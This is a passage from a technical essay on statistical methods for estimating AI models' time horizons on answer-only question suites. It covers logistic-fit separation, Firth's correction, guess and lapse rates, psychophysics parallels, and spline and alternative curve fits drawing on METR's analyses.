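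A few dozen well-spread questions should therefore be enough to avoid separation in most cases. A large suite offers less protection if it has a gap in the middle of its range of task lengths. The curve for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct has a finite slope because the model failed 5 percent of SWAA items and had rare successes on HCAST. A model with a perfect score on SWAA and zero on HCAST would have separated data despite attempting more than 150 tasks.

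### Firth's correction and weak priors

The usual remedy for separation comes from David Firth, who proposed it in 1993 for a different purpose: reducing the bias of estimates from small samples. Instead of maximising the log-likelihood ℓ, his method maximises

ℓ + ½ ln |I|.

Here |I| is the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely data from these tasks could estimate the two unknown numbers if the curve being tried were the true one. As the curve approaches a vertical drop, the predicted success rates approach 0 and 100 percent, so |I| approaches zero and its logarithm falls without limit. This fall outweighs the tiny gains in ℓ from making the curve steeper. Heinze and Schemper observed in 2002 that the method gave finite estimates in extensive simulations with separated data. Kosmidis and Firth later proved that it always does under a condition that, for a success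 curve, means the tasks must have at least two different lengths.

With exactly two lengths and equal weights, the method reduces to something simple. Apart from a constant, the added term is

½ ln[p₁(1 − p₁)] + ½ ln[p₂(1 − p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the predicted success rates at the two lengths. This is the same as adding half a success and half a failure at each length before fitting the curve. In the separated example, 20 of 20 becomes 20.5 of 21, and 0 of 20 becomes 0.5 of 21. The slope is then about 5.4 and the horizon is 1 minute.

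A finite estimate is an improvement, but the 1 minute comes from the question lengths the experimenter chose. It is the geometric mean of 30 seconds and 2 minutes, and the model's true horizon could be anywhere between them.

Firth's method helps even less with data set B, which isn't separated. Its three estimates for 2, 4 and 6 successes at 16 minutes are 2.9, 2.2 and 1.1 minutes, almost the same as before. The method can also leave the horizon undefined. If a model fails all 20 questions at each of the two lengths, each adjusted success rate is 0.5 in 21. The fitted line then has finite coefficients, but it is flat and never reaches 50 percent.

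Another drawback is that the method pulls predicted success rates towards one half. *Performance of Firth-and logF-type penalized methods in risk prediction* found that this biased the average predicted probability upwards, and recommended a different penalty that does not shift the curve's overall level. With 20 questions per length, the effect is small, raising the average predicted success rate in data set B from 30 to 31 percent.

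A weak prior, meaning a mild assumption about which slopes are plausible, also keeps β finite. A common choice for separated data is a Cauchy distribution centred on 0 with a scale of 2.5. *Evaluation of logistic regression models and effect of covariates for case–control study* describes this prior, which Gelman and colleagues proposed. Its long tails still allow a steep slope when the data support one.

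Centring the prior on zero favours flat curves, which is awkward for data set B because a flatter curve there means a shorter horizon. The penalty that METR removed in March 2026 also flattened curves, and at its old setting it would reduce data set B's horizon from 2.3 to 2.1 minutes. METR considered pulling each slope towards the average across models instead, which makes more sense when other models' results are available. METR also tested giving all models the same slope, which is the limit of this approach as the pull gets stronger.

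### More questions, a borrowed slope or an upper bound

Adding shorter questions is the most reliable fix for data set B. Suppose the experimenter adds 20 one-minute questions and the model solves 13 of them. The horizon stays at 2.3 minutes. But if the number of 16-minute questions solved changes to 2 or 6, the horizon now moves only to 2.1 or 2.7 minutes, instead of 2.9 or 1.1. The horizon also now gets longer when the model solves more questions, as it should.

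Kwa and colleagues note that measuring a horizon accurately takes many tasks of about that length. The experimenter doesn't know the horizon beforehand, so a sensible approach is to try a few questions at each doubling of human time, then add more around the point where success drops below 50 percent. The added questions should cover the same kinds of problem as the first ones, and the experimenter should choose them by human time without looking at which ones the model solves.

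Cost is a weaker objection to timing people here than it was for METR, which had spent over $150,000 on it by May 2025, according to Kwa. If three people each attempt 20 one-minute questions, the work takes about an hour in total.

*Bring More Data!—A Good Advice?* used simulations and two real examples to compare Firth's correction on the original data with adding observations until separation disappears. Adding observations worked adequately but was inefficient. However, that comparison concerns estimating a coefficient such as β, and estimating a horizon also requires knowing where the curve crosses 50 percent. In data set B, more questions at 4 and 16 minutes would make the slope more precise but leave the crossing outside the range of the data, so twenty questions at one minute would improve the horizon estimate more than another twenty at 16.

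If shorter questions are unavailable, the experimenter can use a slope estimated from other models' answer-only results. If β is fixed at 1, for example, data set B gives a horizon of 3.1 minutes, and changing the 16-minute count to 2 or 6 gives 2.4 or 4.0 minutes. The estimates vary less than with a free slope, and better performance again means a longer horizon.

The borrowed slope might be wrong for this model. A slope of 0.7 gives data set B a horizon of 2.2 minutes, and a slope of 1.3 gives it 3.7 minutes. The same two slopes give data set A horizons of 2.2 and 2.7 minutes. The assumed slope therefore affects the estimate most when the data provide the least evidence about the slope. Anyone who borrows a slope should report the horizon under several plausible slopes.

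The most cautious option is to report only an upper bound. If a model's success rate at some task length is clearly below 50 percent, its horizon must be shorter than that length. This assumes that success doesn't rise with the time humans need for a task, but it doesn't require a straight line in log-odds.

"Clearly" is a demanding condition with 20 questions. A model with an even chance on 4-minute questions would solve 8 or fewer of 20 about a quarter of the time, so data set B doesn't firmly establish that the horizon is below 4 minutes. It does support an upper bound of 16 minutes, since a model with an even chance on 16-minute questions would solve 4 or fewer of 20 only 0.6 percent of the time. To support the 4-minute bound with reasonable confidence, the model would have to solve no more than 5 of the 20 questions at that length, or 40 percent of about 100. These calculations assume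 the questions are independent, and 20 variants of one template would justify much less confidence.

An upper bound on the horizon isn't enough to rank two models whose horizons both fall below it, or to add a point to a trend. It may still be enough for oversight, since knowing that a horizon is well below ten minutes can matter more than knowing whether it is one minute or three.

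## What do lucky guesses and careless errors do to the fit?

The logistic curve used so far approaches 100 percent success on very short tasks and zero on very long ones, but real results often do neither. The *guess rate*, γ, is the chance that a model answers correctly without solving the task, as sometimes happens on multiple-choice questions. The *lapse rate*, λ, is the chance that a model fails a task far within its ability. The plain curve has no term for either, so both change its slope and can move the horizon a long way.

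### The floor under multiple-choice scores

Suppose that a model solves a question with the probability given by the logistic curve, and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its probability of a correct answer is

p = γ + (1 − γ)σ(β(ln h − ln t)).

With four options, the guessing rate γ is 0.25. At t = h, the model solves half the questions and guesses a quarter of the rest correctly, so it scores 62.5 percent. Its raw score falls to 50 percent only where it solves a third of the questions, which makes the odds of solving 1/2. Those odds equal (h/t)^β, so with a slope of β = 1, this happens at t = 2h. Using the 50 percent point of the raw score as the horizon would then give twice the true value.

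The error is a factor of 2^(1/β), which is about 1.4 for a slope of 2 and 4 for a slope of 0.5. On yes-or-no questions, guessing gives a model a score of at least 50 percent at every length, so the raw scores never cross 50 percent.

"True" here implies a slightly different definition of the horizon. A success curve counts every correct answer, including lucky guesses, but a horizon meant to measure unwritten reasoning should count only the questions the model solves. In the formula above, h is the human time at which the model solves half of the questions.

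A plain logistic fit can misestimate the horizon by more than a factor of two. The invented model with a 40-second horizon and a slope of 1 would score as follows on four-option questions.

| Human time | Solved | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 89% | 92% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 85% |
| 20 seconds | 67% | 75% |
| 40 seconds | 50% | 62.5% |
| 80 seconds | 33% | 50% |
| 160 seconds | 20% | 40% |

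With equal numbers of questions at each length, a plain fit to these scores gives a horizon of 85 seconds and a slope of 0.8. If the experimenter adds the same number of questions at each of 320, 640 and 1,280 seconds, the estimate rises to about 2 minutes, three times the true value. The model solves few of the added questions, but lucky guesses keep its scores at 33, 29 and 27 percent, and the plain curve has to flatten to get close to them. With γ = 0.25 in the formula, the fit gives 40 seconds in both cases.

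Correcting the scores before fitting the plain curve can give impossible results when samples are small. The correction, (S − γ)/(1 − γ), turns 62.5 percent back into 50, but a model that gets 3 of 20 four-option questions right, two fewer than expected by chance, would get a corrected score of −13 percent. Putting γ into the curve's formula instead avoids this.

The correction removes the bias but not the noise from guessing. At the horizon, a four-option question provides only 60 percent as much information about the share that a model solves as an open question does. For questions that the model solves 10 percent of the time, the figure is 23 percent. Multiple choice therefore loses the largest share of information on questions longer than the horizon.

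Open-ended questions can have a guess rate too. The remainder when 47 × 23 is divided by 9 has only nine possible values, so a random guess among them is right 11 percent of the time. At a slope of 1, this guess rate alone makes the 50 percent time horizon estimated from raw scores 29 percent too long. Asking for the product itself, 1,081, makes a lucky guess very unlikely.

Models don't guess at random either. One that can rule out two of four options has an effective guess rate of 50 percent, while one that picks a wrong option based on a common mistake does worse than chance. Experimenters in psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli, have the same problem and usually set the guess rate γ to one over the number of options. Treutwein and Strasburger (1999) caution in *Fitting the psychometric function* that if only the parameter of interest is left free, fixing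 the others at wrong values can bias its estimate by an unknown amount.

### METR's guess rate of zero

Kwa and colleagues set the guess rate to zero for every task, although they note that some SWAA items offer a 25 percent chance of guessing correctly. When they timed people on the multiple-choice items, they allowed only one selection, to discourage random guessing, but they did not correct the models' scores for guessing.

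They report that this choice affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which is plausible. Later models solve nearly all of SWAA, so they have few items left to guess. Their horizons also fall among longer tasks, which require working code or a specific finding, so luck rarely helps. But most SWAA families are multiple choice, so luck may account for a good part of GPT-2's 40 percent on SWAA. If so, its 2-second horizon is too long.

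In an answer-only suite, most models could be in GPT-2's position, because their horizons fall among short questions, which are the easiest to write as multiple choice. If all the models had the same slope and all the questions had four options, the raw 50 percent points in seconds would all be too long by the same factor. The ranking of models and the growth rate would not change.

If the short questions are open-ended and the long ones are multiple choice, guessing raises scores only on the long ones, so the model appears to handle length better than it does. Each question therefore needs its own guessing rate, γ. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which estimates horizons from nine existing benchmarks, adds such a chance-accuracy term to the logistic formula for multiple-choice benchmarks.

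### Why one careless error flattens the curve

A lapse rate lowers the top of the curve in the same way that a guess rate raises the bottom:

p = γ + (1 − γ − λ)σ(β(ln h − ln t)).

The lapse rate λ limits success to at most 1 − λ, however short the task. People lapse because they get distracted or press the wrong key. An answer-only model might fail an easy question because its answer is in the wrong format, the wording is ambiguous, or the answer key is wrong. If the experimenter always takes the model's most probable answer, the model will fail such a question on every attempt, so repeating the question doesn't average out the error.

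These failures strongly affect the plain fit because of the logarithm in the log-likelihood. A failed attempt contributes ln(1 − p), which is −2.3 if the curve predicted 90 percent success, −4.6 for 99 percent and −6.9 for 99.9 percent, with no lower limit.

Suppose a model answers nine of ten very easy questions correctly. A steep curve that predicts 99.9 percent success on each has a log-likelihood of −6.9 for these ten results, nearly all of it from the single failure. A flatter curve that predicts 90 percent has a log-likelihood of −3.3, which makes the same results almost 40 times as probable. Because the plain curve has to reach 100 percent eventually, lowering its predictions for easy questions means making it shallower, which changes its predictions everywhere else. A lucky guess on a very long question also flattens the curve.

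How far careless errors move the fitted horizon depends on where the true horizon lies in the suite's range of lengths. Suppose a model has a true 50% horizon of 160 seconds, a slope of 2 and a lapse rate of 5 percent, and it answers equal numbers of open questions at the six lengths from 5 to 160 seconds. A plain fit to its average scores gives a slope of only 1.07. It overestimates the 50% horizon at 190 seconds and underestimates the 80% horizon at 52 seconds, when the true value is 80. If the true 50% horizon is instead 40 seconds, with the same slope and lapse rate, the fitted value is only slightly off, at about 36 seconds.

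The slope penalty that METR removed had the same effect, moving horizons near the ends of the suite more than those near the middle.

### Counting every short task as solved

METR examined this effect in its data in March 2026, using its software tasks and agents that could reason in writing. It changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model had solved every task under 15 minutes, then refitted the curve. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. These figures imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to over 0.9.

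Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon fell substantially. METR thinks this is probably because its horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. When a suite has few tasks longer than a model's horizon, failures on tasks that take a few minutes can shift the point where the curve crosses 50%, even when that point is at several hours.

The test probably overstates the effect of carelessness, because a model can also fail a 14-minute task because it lacks the ability. The single-step SWAA items can't account for much of the change, since METR found that dropping all of them moved horizons by less than 10 percent. The failures that mattered were more likely on the shorter HCAST tasks, and some of those may have come from lack of ability rather than carelessness.

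METR also tried a milder remedy, along with several curves of other shapes. It multiplied the predicted success rate by 0.995, so the predicted chance of failure is always at least 1 in 200. A failure on an easy task then lowers the log-likelihood by at most about 5.3 (−ln 0.005). METR took the 0.995 from research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail trivial tasks between once in 200 and once in 100 attempts, but says it did not consider the exact value carefully.

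The ceiling made much less difference than the 15-minute test did. Figures from a later step in METR's analysis imply that it reduced Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to a little over 11, and raised the 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to 77. The curve with a ceiling predicted results on held-out task families about as well as the plain curve, so METR's data give little reason to prefer either. An answer-only suite might need a lower ceiling, because a model that can't think before it answers has no chance to notice that it has misread the question.

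### Lapse rates in psychophysics

Psychophysicists faced this problem long before language models existed. In a typical experiment, an observer tries to detect stimuli of varying intensity, and the experimenter fits an S-shaped curve to the share of correct responses. An observer who blinks can miss even the brightest stimulus.

Wichmann and Hill (2001) give an example in which one careless error nearly halves the slope of the fitted curve. A hypothetical observer completes six blocks of trials, choosing between two alternatives on each trial, and gets the first 49 trials right in the block with the strongest stimulus. The fitted slope at that point is 1.045. The observer then blinks on the 50th trial and guesses wrongly, which lowers the score for that block from 100 to 98 percent and the slope to 0.560. If the experimenter also fits a lapse rate, the estimated rate is 1.4 percent and the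 slope is 1.062, almost what it was before the blink.

That example uses an unusually strong stimulus in the last block, so Wichmann and Hill also simulated 672,000 experiments with more ordinary designs and lapse rates from 0 to 5 percent. Fixing the lapse rate at zero led them to underestimate the slope by up to 30 percent. The most biased designs included stimuli where the underlying curve was above 90 percent. Collecting more data narrowed the confidence intervals without reducing the bias, so with 960 trials the true value often lay outside the 95 percent interval.

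They recommended estimating the lapse rate along with the other parameters but keeping it between 0 and 6 percent. In their simulations, this practically removed the bias with at least 480 trials. A fixed nonzero value, like METR's 0.995, worked only if the true lapse rate was within about one percentage point of it. One of them regularly found fitted rates from 0 to 5 percent for a single observer, so no single constant would have worked.

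Prins (2012), in *The psychometric function*, repeated the simulations and confirmed that assuming no lapses causes serious bias. But he could not reproduce the success of freeing the lapse rate, which in his simulations left systematic bias in both the slope and the threshold (the counterpart of the horizon). He writes on a page about his research, *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, that this was especially so when an adaptive procedure chose each stimulus based on earlier responses.

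Adding answer-only questions near the 50 percent point after a first trial is also an adaptive procedure, and it leaves few very easy questions for estimating a lapse rate.

### Can a small suite tell them apart?

The full formula has four unknown numbers, and many combinations of them may fit a small data set equally well. This is the main objection to estimating a floor and a ceiling from the same results as the horizon. Data set A is the simplest example. It has only two success rates, 60 percent at 2 minutes and 20 percent at 8 minutes, and every curve in this table passes exactly through both.

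| Guess rate | Lapse rate | Slope β | Solves half, lapses aside (h) | Raw success is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.29 | 2.7 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 0 | 5% | 1.34 | 3.0 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| 0 | 10% | 1.40 | 3.3 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| 10% | 0 | 1.66 | 2.3 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| 10% | 10% | 1.77 | 2.7 minutes | 2.7 minutes |

The length at which raw success is 50 percent hardly changes, because it lies between the two lengths the experimenter tested. But h ranges from 2.3 to 3.3 minutes, and the 40 answers give no reason to prefer one row over another.

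The choice between the last two columns depends on which errors should count. Wichmann and Hill define the threshold by the inner curve because they regard guesses and lapses as nuisances. For answer-only work, discounting lucky guesses and formatting errors seems right, because neither reflects reasoning. Slips in the reasoning itself are harder to discount. If a model makes them on 5 percent of easy questions, they are part of how reliably it can think without writing, and the raw curve describes that reliability better.

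More data of the same kind may not pin down the lapse rate. Palamedes Toolbox's *Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a tutorial for curve-fitting software, simulates 3,000 trials at five stimulus levels for an observer who never lapses. The highest score at any level is 85 percent. The best-fitting curve has a lapse rate of 6.6 percent, but curves with lapse rates of 0 and 10 percent fit almost equally well. These curves are nearly identical across the tested range and separate only beyond it. No stimulus in the simulation was so easy that a mistake would almost certainly have been a lapse.

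Data set B has the same defect, and fitting it with an unlimited lapse rate could produce absurd results. A curve with a ceiling of 50 percent fits its 40 and 20 percent success rates as well as the plain curve does, but would give the language model no 50% horizon. Limiting the lapse rate, for example to Wichmann and Hill's 6 percent, rules this out.

The guess rate is easier to handle, since the experimenter usually knows how many answers are possible and can fix γ for each question. To estimate the lapse rate, the tutorial suggests adding "free trials", questions so easy that an error is almost certainly a lapse. *Psychophysical measurements in children* describes a similar use of "catch trials". These questions are easy to add when testing a language model. They don't need precise human times, because any time of a second or two puts them at the top of the curve, and a longer test doesn't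 cause errors from boredom.

The easy questions used to estimate the lapse rate need to resemble the real questions. A hundred items asking which day follows Tuesday could reveal a formatting problem but would miss careless slips in arithmetic. A hundred items also give only a rough estimate. If the model fails 2 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for its lapse rate runs from about 0.2 to 7 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 items without a failure.

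The tutorial also recommends sharing one lapse rate across conditions, which for an answer-only suite could mean estimating a single λ for each model from all of its task families. This works if formatting causes most lapses, since a model that writes "one" for "1" in one family probably does so in others. A faulty answer key affects only particular questions, and it is better to correct the key than to model its errors. Easy questions that every strong model fails are good ones to check first.

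## Does success fall steadily with the logarithm of human time?

The logistic fit assumes that, for any one model, every doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount, whether from 5 to 10 seconds or from 5 to 10 minutes. Results on very short and very long tasks can therefore help locate the horizon, but a bend in the true curve can shift the estimate. The curve for METR's software tasks does seem to bend, in the range of minutes.

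Across METR's whole task suite, success appears to fall fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. When Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all their models, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80 percent of the variation. They thought the logistic curves for single models also fitted fairly well, apart from the jump in success between the SWAA and HCAST tasks. But the suite covers about 17 doublings of human time, and the range from 2 to 30 minutes covers only about four, so a line can fit the whole suite well and still be wrong in that range.

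### One bent curve for 26 AI models

Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve and estimated its shape from METR's data. They had results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks from 79 families. Their simpler alternative, called the spline fit here, is

log-odds of success = α − β f(log₂ t).

Each AI model has its own α, which measures its ability, while β and the function f are the same for all 26. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI models. It is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, which can level off but never fall. If f(x) = x, the equation becomes the logistic fit with a shared slope that Nguyen and Fithian used as their baseline.

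They kept f fairly simple, with only four interior knots (points where the pieces join). They also fixed its values at the suite's shortest and longest human times. Without these fixed values, doubling f and halving β would give the same success curves, so the data could not determine either.

Their combined model, which draws on item response theory, uses the same kind of function for the average difficulty at each length, then adds adjustments for family and task. These adjustments come from normal distributions centred on zero, whose spread can change with human time. If all 26 AI models fail a particular 5-minute task, the spline fit treats this as 26 pieces of evidence that 5-minute tasks are hard, while the combined model can attribute most of the failures to that one task. This should make f less sensitive to a few odd tasks. The combined model also accounts for the fact that repeated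 attempts tend to agree.

### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

In both versions, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and elsewhere it rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The effect is largest for six AI models, including GPT-4o, that had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian grouped the tasks into bins, each covering a fourfold range of human time, and compared the observed success rates with the fitted curves. The bent curves level off with the observed rates through the flat stretch, while the baseline keeps falling. The 50% time horizons of these six models changed substantially, and some moved outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

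For the strongest AI models, the three fits nearly coincide. These models succeed on most tasks within the flat stretch, so their success rates fall to 50 percent at longer times, where difficulty rises steeply again. For the weakest models, the fits differ mainly in the tail. If answer-only questions had a similar flat stretch, an answer-only horizon of a few minutes would be the hardest to estimate, because the curve would be flat where it crosses 50 percent.

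A bent curve will always fit the data it was estimated from at least as well as a straight one, so Nguyen and Fithian also tested predictions. They divided the 79 families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from a fit to the other four. They used four scores:

- The log score is the same quantity that the logistic fit optimises.
- The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result.
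- The remaining two scores judge the 50% and 80% time horizons directly.

The score for the 80% horizon adds a penalty of 0.8 for each failure on a task shorter than the estimated horizon and 0.2 for each success on a longer one. For tasks that the AI model solves with probability p, the expected penalty is 0.8(1 − p) if the estimated horizon is above them and 0.2p if it is below. These are equal when p is 80 percent, so the expected penalty is lowest when the estimate equals the true horizon. The 50% score uses equal penalties for failures and successes. Because these scores are noisy at a single level, Nguyen and Fithian averaged each over the levels within five percentage points of it.

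They calculated all four scores with three weightings: equal weight for every task, equal weight for every family, and METR's square-root compromise. Both the combined model and the spline fit beat the baseline on all 12 resulting measures. These measures reuse the same predictions, so they are far from independent and shouldn't be read as 12 separate confirmations.

Most of the confidence intervals for individual AI models also include no improvement, and the evidence becomes convincing only when the results are pooled. An experimenter who measures only one model would therefore be unlikely to establish a bend like this.

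Leaving out families doesn't test whether the bend would appear outside METR's suite, because all the families come from that suite. If METR happened to choose unusually hard 3-minute tasks and unusually easy 20-minute ones, all five fits could bend in the same place and predict the left-out families well.

A different analysis of METR's data found less curvature. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted an item response model in which difficulty rises linearly with log human time, then checked how individual tasks scattered around the line. Moss saw "not too much curvature" and judged the linear fit decent, but found that tasks of the same length varied in difficulty much more than one would like.

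These two readings conflict less than they seem to. Moss was judging the whole range, where Nguyen and Fithian also find that a straight line is roughly right. Moss's main analysis also appears to leave out models older than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models solve most tasks that take people a few minutes, so their results give little evidence about which of those tasks are harder. The disagreement is still a reason for some caution about exactly where the flat stretch begins and ends.

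### Why a flat stretch makes the horizon unstable

Estimating a horizon means reading the success curve backwards, from a probability to a human time h. A small error in the log-odds shifts ln h by that error divided by the local slope. Near 50 percent, an error of 5 percentage points in the success rate changes the log-odds by 0.2. This shifts ln h by 0.2 if the slope is 1, changing the horizon by 22 percent, but by 2 if the slope is 0.1, changing the horizon by a factor of more than seven.

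An error of 5 points is not unusual, because a success rate near 50 percent measured on 100 unrelated questions has a standard error of about 5 points.

Two more invented models show how this affects comparisons. For both, the log-odds of success fall by 0.1 per doubling of human time between 20 and 160 seconds, and by 0.7 per doubling outside that range. The stronger model's log-odds are 0.3 higher at every length.

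| Human time | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 80% | 85% |
| 10 seconds | 67% | 73% |
| 20 seconds | 50% | 57% |
| 40 seconds | 48% | 55% |
| 80 seconds | 45% | 52% |
| 160 seconds | 43% | 50% |
| 320 seconds | 27% | 33% |
| 640 seconds | 15% | 20% |

The stronger model's 50% time horizon is eight times the weaker model's (160 seconds versus 20 seconds), although their success rates never differ by more than about 7 percentage points. On the steep parts of the curve, lengthening the horizon eightfold would require enough extra ability to raise success on a given question from 50 to 89 percent.

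A plain logistic fit to these success rates, with equal numbers of questions at each length, gives horizons of 42 and 76 seconds. Both are wrong by a factor of about two. But these horizons reflect the small gap in ability between the two models better than the true horizons do, and they would change much less if the experimenter repeated the test with new questions. A straight line averages over the bend, so it loses some information about time but keeps the information about ability. This may be why METR's horizons closely track the ability scores from the combined model.

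The success rates in the table are a better guide than either horizon to whether a model can do two minutes' worth of human thinking without writing. Both models solve roughly half of the questions across the range from 20 seconds to nearly 3 minutes of human time.

Nguyen and Fithian recommend showing such success rates alongside the horizons. They plot each AI model's predicted success at a few fixed human times, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against its release date. When two lines are close together, as the lines for 4 and 15 minutes are, a move from one horizon to the other means little.

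### Other curve shapes

A shared bend is only one way in which the logistic curve could be wrong. Alexander Barry, who wrote METR's research note of March 2026, compared it with about ten alternatives on the same software tasks. Some have a different fixed shape. The Cauchy curve,

p = ½ + arctan(x)/π,

where x is a multiple of ln h − ln t, approaches 100 percent and zero much more slowly than the logistic curve. The Weibull curve comes from the study of survival times, with a failed task taking the place of a death. In its simplest form, it is

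p = (½)^(t/h).

The three shapes differ the most at times far from the horizon. In this table, each has a 50% time horizon of 40 seconds. The logistic curve has a slope of 1, and the Cauchy curve is equally steep at the horizon.

| Human time | Logistic | Cauchy | Simple Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 98% | 89% | 98% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 76% | 84% |
| 40 seconds | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 160 seconds | 20% | 24% | 6% |

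The Weibull curve is worth considering for answer-only work because it can follow from simple assumptions. If a problem is a chain of similar steps, and the model has the same small chance of getting each one wrong, its success rate falls by a constant factor with each added step. If people also take about the same time over each step, this gives the simple Weibull curve exactly. The log-odds then fall by more with each doubling of human time, by 0.7 between 5 and 10 seconds but by 1.6 between 80 and 160 seconds. Long multiplication might behave like this, but a mixed set of questions probably would not.

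Barry's other alternatives assume less about the curve's shape. Local regression estimates success at each length from the half of the tasks closest to it. Isotonic regression assumes only that success never rises with human time. He also tried a monotone spline, this time fitted separately to each model, and a rolling average over tasks within a factor of two in length.

The reasonable methods gave 50% time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5. Its horizon was nearest the end of the suite, and the estimates for most other models varied less. The shared-slope logistic curve predicted left-out families best on both of Barry's measures of error. Local regression, the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic versions, including the one with a reliability ceiling, gave similar results, but the Cauchy curve and isotonic regression were not in this group. Barry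 cautions that he didn't spend much time on each method and that some may contain mistakes.

This result appears to conflict with Nguyen and Fithian's, since a flexible curve won in only one of the two comparisons. They suggest that the results differ because of whether the models share a spline. A separate spline is fitted to one model's results on 228 tasks and picks up a lot of noise, while a shared spline can be fitted to all 26 sets of results.

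Thomas Kwa had expected this in METR's January post. He wrote that a monotone spline for the log-odds would be better in principle, but that METR had too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. A more elaborate model would also take longer to run, and METR's analysis already involves about 300,000 logistic fits. He recommends a spline to anyone who has a large enough benchmark and wants horizons at success rates above 50 percent.

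Flexible curves can also fail to give a horizon. When Barry added random noise to the human times to see how it affected the results, some of the local regression curves for Claude Opus 4.6 never crossed 50 percent.

### The case for a shared slope

Barry arrived at the shared slope by pulling each model's slope towards the average across all the models. Predictions for the missing families kept improving as he increased the pull, up to the limit where all the slopes are equal. In Nguyen and Fithian's comparison, separate slopes did better on only one score, the one for the 50% horizon with every task weighted equally.

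This shows that with about 230 tasks, the noise in estimating each model's slope separately does more harm than ignoring the true differences between slopes. It doesn't show that all models have the same slope, so the benefit of sharing one in a small answer-only suite depends on the slopes there being about as similar as those in METR's data.

The choice can matter for individual models. Figures from a later step in METR's analysis imply that a shared slope reduces Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon from 12 hours to a little over 8. In its study of other domains, METR couldn't estimate a slope where only an overall benchmark score was available, so it used the average slope from its software suite. It warns that this can produce large errors when the horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length, and asks researchers to use results for individual tasks when they can.

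A shared slope also means that two models' success curves can never cross, because the stronger model's odds of success are higher by the same factor at every length. But one answer-only model might remember more facts and arithmetic results, while another can carry out more steps before its first token. The first would then do better on short questions and the second on long ones. Leaving out one family at a time, as Barry did, would show whether separate slopes predict the answers better.

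### Would answer-only results have the same flat stretch?

There is good reason to doubt that the range from 2 to 30 minutes is special for answer-only responses, because METR's results in that range come from agents working through many steps. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose horizon was a few minutes. In 12 of them the agent kept repeating an action that had already failed, and in 8 it gave up too early. Only 6 failed because of a mistake in mental arithmetic or reasoning. An agent could get stuck in a loop on a 3-minute task almost as easily as on a 20-minute one, which might help explain why success levels off. Answer-only responses can't fail this way because they consist of a single step. However, the 31 runs were a random sample of failures, not limited to tasks of these lengths.

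The flat stretch also begins soon after the task format changes from SWAA to HCAST, and this change could produce a step in difficulty near one minute. A smooth curve fitted across such a step might make the trend in success just beyond it look flatter than it is.

The human times may also contribute. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 timed attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25 and 75 percent of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. Because that share varies so much, a 15-minute task may contain little more real work than a 6-minute one.

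METR's newer tasks probably won't settle whether success falls steadily with the logarithm of human time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the group's November update added tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones, and more open-ended work.

Answer-only success still need not fall in a straight line. An answer-only suite could easily have a flat stretch of its own, at different lengths and for different reasons. If the questions between 30 seconds and 2 minutes are mostly about facts that people have to look up, a model's success will depend on what it remembers and hardly at all on how long the search takes. On a suite of serial arithmetic, success could instead fall more steeply as length increases, as it does in the simple Weibull curve.

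Human time can even be a poor predictor of success across a whole domain. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR found only a low correlation between human time and success on video-understanding tasks. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should roughly track hours of work. Kwa writes in METR's January post that he still doesn't know why.

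### How to check

The simplest check is to sort the questions into bins of human time and plot the observed success rates against the fitted curve. Bins that each span one doubling of time would suit a range of seconds to minutes, if there are enough questions to fill them. The error bars should treat each task family as one unit. Nguyen and Fithian's error bars in such plots are too narrow because they treat repeated attempts as independent.

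A small suite can detect only a large bend in the success curve. The invented model with a 40-second horizon and a slope of 1 solves 67 percent of 20-second questions and 33 percent of 80-second ones, a fall of 33 points, compared with zero if the curve were flat there. With 20 unrelated questions at each length, the 95 percent interval for the difference extends about 30 points either way, so the test would barely distinguish the two cases. With 50 at each length, the interval extends about 20 points either way. Running more models on the same 40 questions would help less than adding questions, because an unlucky choice of questions affects every model similarly.

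Another quick check is to refit the curve using only questions near the estimated horizon, say within a factor of four, and compare the slopes. In the example with the flat stretch, the log-odds fall by 0.35 per doubling in the fit to all eight lengths, while the true figure around the horizon is 0.1. A difference that large would be a clear warning, although the local slope is noisy in a small suite.

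With results from several models of different strengths, the experimenter can estimate the curve's shape directly. Nguyen and Fithian describe a two-step procedure that is easier than either of their main fits and that they found nearly as good. The experimenter first fits an ordinary item response model, ignoring human time, to get a difficulty for every question, then plots the difficulties against log human time and draws a monotone curve through them. Questions that every model solves, or that none does, need a prior or a correction like Firth's, because their estimated difficulty would otherwise be infinite.

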